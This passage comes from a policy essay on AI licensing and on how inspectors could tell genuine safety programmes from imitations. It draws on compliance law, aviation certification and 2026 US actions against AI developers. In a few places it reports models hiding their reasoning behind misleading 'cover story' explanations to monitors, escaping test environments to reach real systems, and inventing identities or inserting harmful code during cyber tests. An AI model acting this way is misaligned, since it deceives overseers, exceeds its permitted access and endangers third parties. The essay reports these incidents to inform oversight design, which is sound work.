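Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The daily work may be similar, since both read internal records, question staff and see decisions as people make them. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority that has a legal right to the bank's records and can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove the supervisor for being difficult.

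A month before Anthropic announced the details, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties don't prove that METR is lenient, and its criticism of Anthropic's February report is some evidence that it isn't. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because the arrangement began with a voluntary promise and Anthropic has already withdrawn one such promise this year.

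METR has one advantage over American bank supervisors in that it can publish its conclusions and complain about redactions. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, so depositors seldom learn what an examiner thought of their bank. ARI's plan would assign a standing federal team to supervise each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. A legislature could also keep using private evaluators and make their access a licence condition, so a company that expelled them would risk losing its right to operate.

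## Signs that separate substance from show

An examiner inside Company B could open thousands of files and question hundreds of people, so they would need to know what to look for. American prosecutors have a similar problem. When employees break the law, their company usually says it had a compliance programme. Prosecutors then have to decide whether the programme was real, which affects whether they charge the company and how large a penalty they seek.

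The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three questions to ask about a company's compliance programme. Is it well designed? Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources and power for it to work? Does it work in practice? The Department contrasts a working programme with a "paper program", which exists in documents but has not been properly staffed, reviewed or revised. It also warns prosecutors not to treat the detailed questions in its guidance as a checklist or formula. That seems wise, because companies could prepare for a fixed checklist much as Volkswagen prepared for a fixed emissions test.

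### The three questions at an AI company

A well-designed programme fits the risks of the business. Company B's framework would be badly designed if it covered only the public chatbot while its engineers let an unreleased model run code overnight. Prosecutors also consider whether a company reviews its risks from a "snapshot" or from continuous operating data. If B reviewed its risks only once a year, it would miss every model trained since the last review.

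The Department suggests judging resources by comparing the technology a company uses to find market opportunities with the technology it uses to detect risks. At an AI company, the examiner could compare computing power. If B's product teams have 50,000 chips and its safety testers have 50, the testers probably can't examine much of what the product teams build. The examiner should also ask which of the testers' requests B refused, and why.

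The hardest thing to judge is whether a programme works in practice. The Department accepts that no programme prevents all misconduct, so one failure doesn't prove that a programme was useless. Prosecutors have a crime to investigate, so they can trace which controls failed and who missed the warnings. A licensing authority has to decide before any disaster happens, so it must learn from smaller events, such as delayed launches and failed tests. It also has to carry out an adequacy check.

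### A finding that changed a launch

Prosecutors ask whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or modified a deal. The equivalent at an AI company is a safety finding that delayed or changed a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) then reported that OpenAI would release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. The restriction is better evidence than a delay alone because a particular finding led to a particular change, and an examiner can check whether ordinary customers can use the restricted abilities.

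Company B could fake a delay by announcing a March launch when its engineers already expected to finish in June, and then citing safety as the reason it missed March. Launch plans and sales forecasts from before the finding would expose this, especially if the sales team had already promised customers a model in June.

B could also take credit for withholding a model it never intended to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used heavily for coding and other internal work. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. A regulator can therefore learn little about Anthropic's caution from its decision not to sell Model 2.

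A company may also have no delays because its safeguards were ready on time. In August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. An examiner could test that claim by checking the safeguards. But a long record without delays becomes suspicious. If each launch had a 20 percent chance of revealing a problem that justified a delay, a careful company would have about a 7 percent chance of completing 12 launches without a delay (0.8¹²).

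### Safety staff who can stop work

Company B can easily write a veto into its head of safety's contract, then appoint someone who will never use it or pay the head a bonus for launching on time. The examiner should find out who sets the head of safety's pay, whether the head can meet the board without other executives in the room, and what happened after the last few objections.

The U.S. Department of Justice suggests that companies test their hotlines by tracking a report from start to finish. A licensing authority could test a veto in a similar way. On an ordinary day, without warning, it could ask the safety engineer on duty to halt a training run, then record how long this took and how many managers tried to prevent it. The drill would use some of the company's computing time. It would also be weak evidence of whether managers would accept a halt in the week of a launch, so the examiner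 would still need the record of past objections.

Organisation charts are weaker evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders all reported to its head of safety. Such a change could bring safety specialists closer to the engineers or leave them outnumbered. To help tell which, an examiner could compare the number of specialists, their computing power and how many of their objections were upheld before and after the change.

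Prosecutors also look at staff turnover. Gizmodo listed several departures from OpenAI's safety leadership, including Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for much more capable AI, and Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health and left a year later. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Its former leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, and another safety leader, Heidecke, left days afterwards. These departures are a weak warning sign, because AI researchers change jobs often and rival companies pay them well. The sign would be stronger if safety staff left much faster than product staff of similar seniority, or gave the same reason for leaving.

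### Results on tests the company had not seen

A company can train its model to do well on any test it knows about. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that developers could try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. An authority can check for this by comparing a model's results on a well-known test and a new one.

Suppose Company A's model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests on the well-known test and 92 percent on the new one, while Company B's model refuses 98 percent and 71 percent. B scores higher on the well-known test, but its 27-point drop suggests that the company trained its model for that test. The authority would first have to check that the new test wasn't just harder, for example by running both tests on other companies' models.

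B could record the new questions while its model answered them and use them to prepare for the next inspection. The authority should therefore run the test on computers that B can't monitor, or use each set of questions only once. B could also submit an unusually cautious version of its model. To catch this, the authority could send similar questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers.

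These precautions don't help if the model itself recognises the test. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written misleading "cover story" reasoning for human monitors. An examiner should therefore also read logs of what the model did during real work.

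### Near misses reported against the company's interest

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The announcements are more credible than favourable claims would have been, because they embarrassed companies that were preparing to go public. The Department of Justice similarly treats a company's discovery of its own misconduct as a strong sign that its compliance programme was working, at least if the company then fixes and reports the problem.

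A company that reports some incidents may still be hiding others. It could report ten trivial events, appear open, and leave out a serious one. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported scrutiny of AI security incidents that had not previously been public. Some incidents would also become public even if the developer didn't report them, because the victim has its own records.

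The best check is to compare B's reports with records that B doesn't control. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The models tried, for example, to invent online identities and to slip harmful code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If B ran similar tests on a similar model and reported nothing, the examiner should ask why.

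The examiner can also sample B's logs. Suppose B's model worked through 100,000 sessions in a year and B reported three serious incidents. If the examiner finds five such incidents in a random sample of 1,000 sessions, the true total is probably in the hundreds. B may have hidden the others, or its staff may never have looked for them, but either explanation counts against its application.

If an authority suspends every company that reports a near miss, companies will soon stop reporting them. American prosecutors face the same problem. Under a March 2026 policy, a company that cooperates fully and repairs the damage can often get its penalty cut by 50 to 75 percent, even if its report did not count as voluntary, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A licensing authority could likewise punish a concealed incident much more heavily than a reported one.

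### Agreement between internal and public statements

METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI had sped up its research shows what an examiner with access to both can find. Examiners should compare public and private statements that address the same question and were made at about the same time. If B states on its website that its model is very unlikely to help an attacker, while its forecasters put the chance at 15 percent that same week, B should explain the difference.

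The examiner shouldn't expect everyone at a company to agree. Safety researchers argue about risk constantly, so a file that records no doubts is more worrying than one full of arguments. The public statement should fairly represent the range of views inside the company.

B could keep its file tidy by having managers discuss doubts only by phone or in self-deleting messages. Prosecutors therefore ask which messaging apps a company's staff use and whether it keeps the messages. If B's records become thin in the week before each launch, the examiner can interview the people involved separately and compare their accounts.

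### An example with 100 applicants

None of these signs is perfect, so any inspection will pass some imitators and fail some genuine companies. In an invented example, 100 companies apply for a licence, of which 50 have genuine safety programmes and 50 have good imitations. A document review passes 95 percent of the genuine companies and 80 percent of the imitators. An unannounced inspection passes 80 percent of the genuine companies and 20 percent of the imitators. The table shows averages, so some of its figures include half a company.

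| Check | Genuine companies passed | Imitators passed | Genuine share of those passed | Genuine companies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 47.5 | 40 | 54% | 2.5 |
| Unannounced inspection | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 |

If the authority licensed every applicant, 50 percent of licence holders would be genuine, so the document review achieves very little. The inspection does far better, but it refuses ten companies that deserved a licence. Its value also depends on how many applicants are genuine. If only 20 of the 100 were, the same inspection would pass 16 genuine companies and 16 imitators.

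The inspection keeps out 30 more imitators than the document review but also refuses 7.5 more genuine companies. Leaving aside the cost of inspections, the inspection is the better choice unless refusing a genuine company does more than four times (30 ÷ 7.5) as much harm as licensing an imitator.

Refusing Company A a licence does real harm. Its customers go without a useful model, its rivals gain ground, and its managers may conclude that careful work isn't rewarded. But the authority can correct the mistake by inspecting A again a few weeks later. It may be unable to correct the mistake of licensing B if B's model helps somebody carry out an attack or thieves copy the weights. For the most capable models, licensing an imitator therefore seems likely to do more harm than refusing a careful company. For a model that could do only modest damage, refusing the careful company may be the worse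 mistake, and the document review might be enough.

A second inspection also gives imitators another chance to pass. If the authority reinspected all 50 refused companies, and the second result didn't depend on the first, it would pass eight of the ten genuine companies and eight of the 40 imitators. Licence holders would then include 48 genuine companies and 18 imitators, and the genuine share would fall from 80 to 73 percent. The authority could limit this fall by requiring a company to show what it has changed, or what the inspectors got wrong, before a second inspection.

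### What insiders know

The people who ran Company B's one-afternoon test know how long it took, but they may not tell an examiner if they expect the company to punish them. Whistleblower protection, like that in California's SB 53, is meant to reduce this fear.

A company can imitate openness by setting up a hotline that nobody trusts. The U.S. Department of Justice wants prosecutors to find out whether employees know about a company's hotline, feel comfortable using it and have used it. They should also check whether the company shields itself from whistleblowing by giving false reasons for disciplining people.

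That last question can be hard to answer from outside. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they were safety researchers. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, quotes Achiam's objection that OpenAI had disclosed too little. Achiam accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had mishandled. A licensing authority could ask to see the information and decide whether the company's explanation was credible.

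David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that same month. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and, according to 爱范儿, led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach was no longer careful enough for such capable systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

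Robinson said OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, but didn't accuse it of publishing false reports, and described former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices". If Robinson is right, a company can employ honest people, publish accurate system cards and still be unsafe. An examiner would want specifics from Robinson, such as which launches were too hurried and what the safety team would have done with another month.

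爱范儿 quotes an unimpressed reader who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they had held and sold. Wealth may help explain why people speak up after leaving and not before, though it doesn't make Robinson wrong. People who leave and write essays are also unlikely to be typical, so an examiner should question a random sample of the staff who stayed too.

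According to Mills, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

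OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and there is no way to tell how many of their colleagues agree with them. Reporters also tend to hear more from worried employees than from contented ones. But the worry doesn't seem to be confined to junior staff, since one insider told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A licensing authority could settle part of the question with its own confidential survey, asking all the safety staff whether they would approve the next release and what evidence would change their minds. Because B might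 coach its current staff beforehand, the authority could also survey those who had already left, whom B would have trouble coaching.

### When a false safety claim is illegal

Regulators can already punish some safety-washing without a licensing system. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies and advisers tell investors, settled its first "AI washing" cases, against two investment advisers. The SEC found that one, Delphia, had told clients it used AI to analyse their data when it had no such capability, and that the other, Global Predictions, had also exaggerated its use of AI. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

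Those cases concerned how much AI the advisers used, but similar rules apply to false statements about safety that matter to investors. Anthropic has since gone public, so investors now have a more direct reason to care what it says about its safeguards. A fine as small as Delphia's would not deter Company B, which saves $100 million by imitating Company A, but shareholder lawsuits might.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In general, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If B told its customers that it had tested its model thoroughly when it hadn't, the FTC could act even if B's managers believed the claim.

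On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands of more than 50 pages each. A spokesperson confirmed the inquiry to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*), so investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's AI task force, so the companies may suspect political motives.

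State governments can bring similar cases. Also on 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had built strong protections for younger users. These lawsuits could be expensive. They followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

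Deception law has serious gaps as a substitute for licensing. Regulators can't use it to punish B for spending one afternoon on a test if B openly admits this, and it usually applies only after a company has made a claim and people have relied on it. AI companies never make claims to customers or investors about much of what they do internally. The FTC can act against unfair practices without a false statement, but it is less clear how far this power extends to dangers from a model that no consumer has used.

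The law can also encourage companies to make vaguer safety promises. According to ZURB's summary, the group Guidelight AI Standards graded five AI companies on their published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI scored highest, with three points out of five, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company that breaks a very specific promise may face a claim for deceptive marketing. A cautious legal department might therefore replace "we will shut the model down within an hour" with "we take containment seriously".

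A licence can prevent this by requiring specific statements. If B had to report how many hours its testers spent on each danger, it would have to either admit an embarrassing number or give a false one, which an examiner could check against the staff's calendars.

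## The argument for conditional licences, premise by premise

Requiring Company B to report its testing hours would be a sensible licence condition, but it takes a longer argument to show that governments should require licences at all. The case that Anderljung and colleagues began in 2023 depends on five claims:

1. Some harms from advanced AI would be too great to remedy afterwards.
2. A regulator can say what adequate safety is.
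3. It can find out whether a developer has achieved it.
4. It will refuse or withdraw licences when it should, on published grounds.
5. The gain in safety is worth the cost to competition, research and users.

If all five premises are true, governments should allow the most dangerous AI work only under a licence that depends on safety. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, and independent of the others, should put the chance that all five are true at 33 percent (0.8⁵). But a premise can also be partly true. If regulators can recognise very bad testing but can't measure good testing, a licence could still keep out the worst developers.

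### Harm that comes too late for a remedy

Governments usually tighten safety rules after a disaster. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Society survived that accident and could learn from it, but Mark and Scher doubt that this approach would work against an AI system more intelligent than humans. Even a smaller disaster, such as an engineered disease, could kill so many people that no company could pay the compensation.

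In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against such proposals in an essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They said a licence couldn't keep powerful models out of the wrong hands for long, because the knowledge needed to build them is widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They preferred to strengthen the targets of AI-assisted attacks, such as computer systems. They also feared that licensing would leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could affect thousands of products.

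The cost of AI has fallen rapidly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expected an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years, and no regulator could supervise everybody who has $1 million.

A delay can still be valuable if somebody uses it. Before criminals get a similar model, software companies could repair the flaws that a new model can find. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want take time to build, and a licence could provide some of that time. An American licence would provide less time if a Chinese company published the weights of an equally capable model six months later.

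The objection is much weaker when the risk is an accident inside a leading company. If a new model escapes its developer's control, it doesn't matter that other people could build the same model in two years.

### Saying what is safe enough

Regulators in other industries began work long before they had good standards, and the FDA learned to judge drug trials partly through experience. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress then required drug companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new medicine, but a company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Congress did not require proof that a drug worked, or the FDA's explicit approval, until 1962.

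Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the drug approval model fits AI badly in several ways. The product is hard to define, since developers keep changing their models and other companies build on them. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms. One AI system's failure may also spread to other systems, whereas a bad reaction to a drug normally harms only the patient who took it. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval for AI, and thought governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

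Guha, Lawrence and colleagues were more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They pointed out that experts had not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy, and that it was unclear which part of government should enforce the rules. They also warned that the goals of regulation conflict, so a law that promises safety, accuracy and privacy will have to give up some of one to get more of another.

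Anthropic traded some of its customers' privacy for safety with Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It kept their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. A licensing authority would have to decide how much privacy and usefulness to give up for safety, and experts in AI testing have no special standing to make that decision.

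A regulator can still turn down the worst applications without a complete standard. It can know that one afternoon is too short for a weapons test without knowing whether eight weeks or twelve would be right. This is enough to justify a modest licence that screens out negligence, but not to tell the public that every licensed model is safe.

### Delegated checks and the Boeing 737 MAX

Outsiders can verify much if they have deep access and don't depend on the company for their income. But a licensing authority may not have enough experts, and the easiest place to find more is at the companies applying for licences.

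The FAA has done this for decades. It must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it, but it lets the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

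According to a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), the FAA did not know that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

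The FAA also failed to use its power to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA sent pilots a warning and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and even then several other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

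Large American airliners have nevertheless been very safe under this system, so delegation doesn't always end in disaster. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the choice of its representatives and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them. An AI authority could start with similar rules, but its job would be harder, because the FAA had decades of experience with airliners and a clear idea of what counts as a crash.

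### When official approval misleads

Passengers boarded the 737 MAX partly because they trusted the FAA's certificate. A licence can therefore do harm by leading people to stop checking for themselves.

Suppose 100 companies each offer hospitals a faulty model, and the hospitals' own tests catch 50 of them. The government then introduces a licence based on a document review, which catches only 20. If hospitals keep testing as before, 40 faulty models get through both checks (100 × 0.8 × 0.5). But if hospitals rely on the licence and stop testing, 80 get through, compared with 50 before the licence. A stricter inspection that caught 80 of the faulty models would leave patients better off than having no licence, even if hospitals stopped testing.

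Company B would gain more than Company A from a weak licence, because A's customers already had good reason to trust it. B could also tell a court or a journalist that the government had approved its methods. A licensing system with poor checks would then be a form of government-endorsed safety-washing.

An AI law could forbid developers to advertise a licence as proof of safety. American investment law has a similar rule. A company that sells shares to the public must register them with the SEC, but it commits an offence if it tells investors that registration means the SEC has approved the shares. The AI law could also require each licence to state what the authority had checked and what it had taken on trust, and could leave developers liable for harm that a licensed model causes. These remedies would reduce the problem but not remove it, because many customers won't read the small print.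 The authority would do better to issue no licence for a risk it can't assess.

### The American restrictions of 2026

Supporters of licensing have to show that a government would use its power on published grounds. In 2026 the US government used a similar power without a licensing law.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified process for testing their hacking abilities. According to the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in that part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,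 or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell these users from everyone else, so it switched both models off worldwide.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak in which a user asked Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it accepted that the government should be able to block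 unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

In late June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic would let federal authorities test its future models before release.

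Meanwhile the White House had asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI complied on 26 June, sent experts to Washington to answer questions while the Commerce Department tested the model, and then announced a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* described a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

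#### The administration's account

Officials said they had acted for security reasons. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another, in an Axios report quoted by Transformer, wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If this was the real reason, the order was meant to give defenders more time, which is one of the better arguments for a licence.

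Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models, but said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also said that the letter to Anthropic had not needed review by other departments. He added that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

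#### What critics objected to

The export laws concern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) said that applying them to people who merely use a model was unprecedented, and reported doubts about whether it was legal. Transformer accepted that licensing might be necessary but called this regime arbitrary, because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, describing the approvals as "almost vibes-based".

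The longest critical account is Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center is a progressive think tank that opposes Trump on most things. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the order was about safety or a grudge.

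#### Developments since August

The administration finished its voluntary framework on 1 August and kept it secret. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

On 29 September the White House published the voluntary accord under which companies promised to hire auditors. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

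A presidential task force then adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force commissioned a report on AI risks at its first meeting and did not discuss any new laws or rules. Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports.

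#### What the episode says about discretion

In June the American government stopped a leading company's product, a model that Anthropic had released to hundreds of millions of people. Until then it was reasonable to doubt that any American government would do this. The government may have acted too quickly, whereas the authority in the 737 MAX case was too slow.

The episode gives much less reason to hope that officials will publish the grounds for their decisions. Company A can't prepare for a test whose pass mark is secret. Company B might decide its money is better spent on good relations with officials than on testing. A system like this could reward political skill as readily as a convincing safety document.

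Supporters of licensing can fairly answer that these faults come from acting without a statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the government would have to give written reasons and justify its order at a hearing. A statute would still leave officials some discretion, especially over words such as "imminent". The regulator could publish its danger thresholds, its procedure and the reasons for each refusal, and keep only the exact test questions secret so that developers couldn't train for them.

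### What the Constitution allows

An American licensing law would also have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The trial court treated the program as speech. The appeals court declined to extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine and isn't meant for people to read. The case never reached the Supreme Court and left open the general question of whether code is speech.

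Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Both work for organisations concerned with AI safety, and Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. They expect courts to accept licences for releasing models, even if models count as speech, because a licensing procedure can include safeguards for applicants. They think a law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

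But the safeguards could weaken a licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to go to court quickly and prove that the law didn't protect the film. If judges required the same of an AI regulator, it would have to prove that Company B's model was dangerous, and B would again benefit from having thin evidence.

In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court required less because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city still needed adequate standards to guide its officials, and applicants needed access to a court. An AI licence might qualify for this easier treatment if it depended on whether a model can help build a weapon, but probably not if it depended on the model's political opinions. The James Madison Institute, which prefers voluntary testing, worries that officials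 could withhold approval of models to extract political concessions. Publishing the grounds for licensing decisions would therefore help a licence survive in court as well as make it fairer.

Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. They consider agencies' slow rulemaking procedure the largest obstacle to licensing, ahead of free speech. An agency could take longer to write a rule than a developer takes to replace the model the rule covers.

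### Capture, entrenchment and private certification

Regulated companies can gain so much influence over a regulator that it ends up serving them, which is called regulatory capture. AI companies employ most of the experts, and a regulator's staff may hope to work for them. Licences can also entrench large companies by keeping out small ones. If an application costs $10 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $50 million.

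Both problems appeared in 2026. The White House showed its secret framework to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Two Democratic senators asked the administration about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The White House AI task force may also let companies set up their own body to write safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

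Anthropic planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale could prevent another dispute like the one over Fable 5, and these companies probably know more about jailbreaks than anybody in government. But they would also be deciding which of their own flaws counted as serious.

Legislators can limit entrenchment by exempting small developers or paying for their assessments. Capture is harder to prevent because a regulator will always need information from the industry, even if it publishes its meetings with companies and restricts moves between its staff and theirs. Refusing to pass a licensing law doesn't solve either problem, since the big companies got an early look at the rules even without such a law.

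Ball thinks a single government regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons, and proposes that the government instead authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Each developer could join one or stay out. A developer that met a higher standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Different bodies could try different methods, so one official's mistake would not affect the whole industry.

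This protection would be worth most to the developers whose models customers misuse most. If Company A expects such lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year and Company B expects $100 million, B gains five times as much from a certificate. B would look for the most lenient certifying body, as it would with auditors. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. One strong safeguard would be to withdraw legal protection from every developer that a negligent body had certified, which would give careful developers a reason to leave that body early.

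Another limit of Ball's proposal is that the certificate is voluntary, so a developer can operate without one. The proposal could work well for fraud or ordinary cyberattacks, where developers have good reason to fear lawsuits, but it offers less protection against the disasters that led people to propose licences.

### Whether the gains are worth the cost

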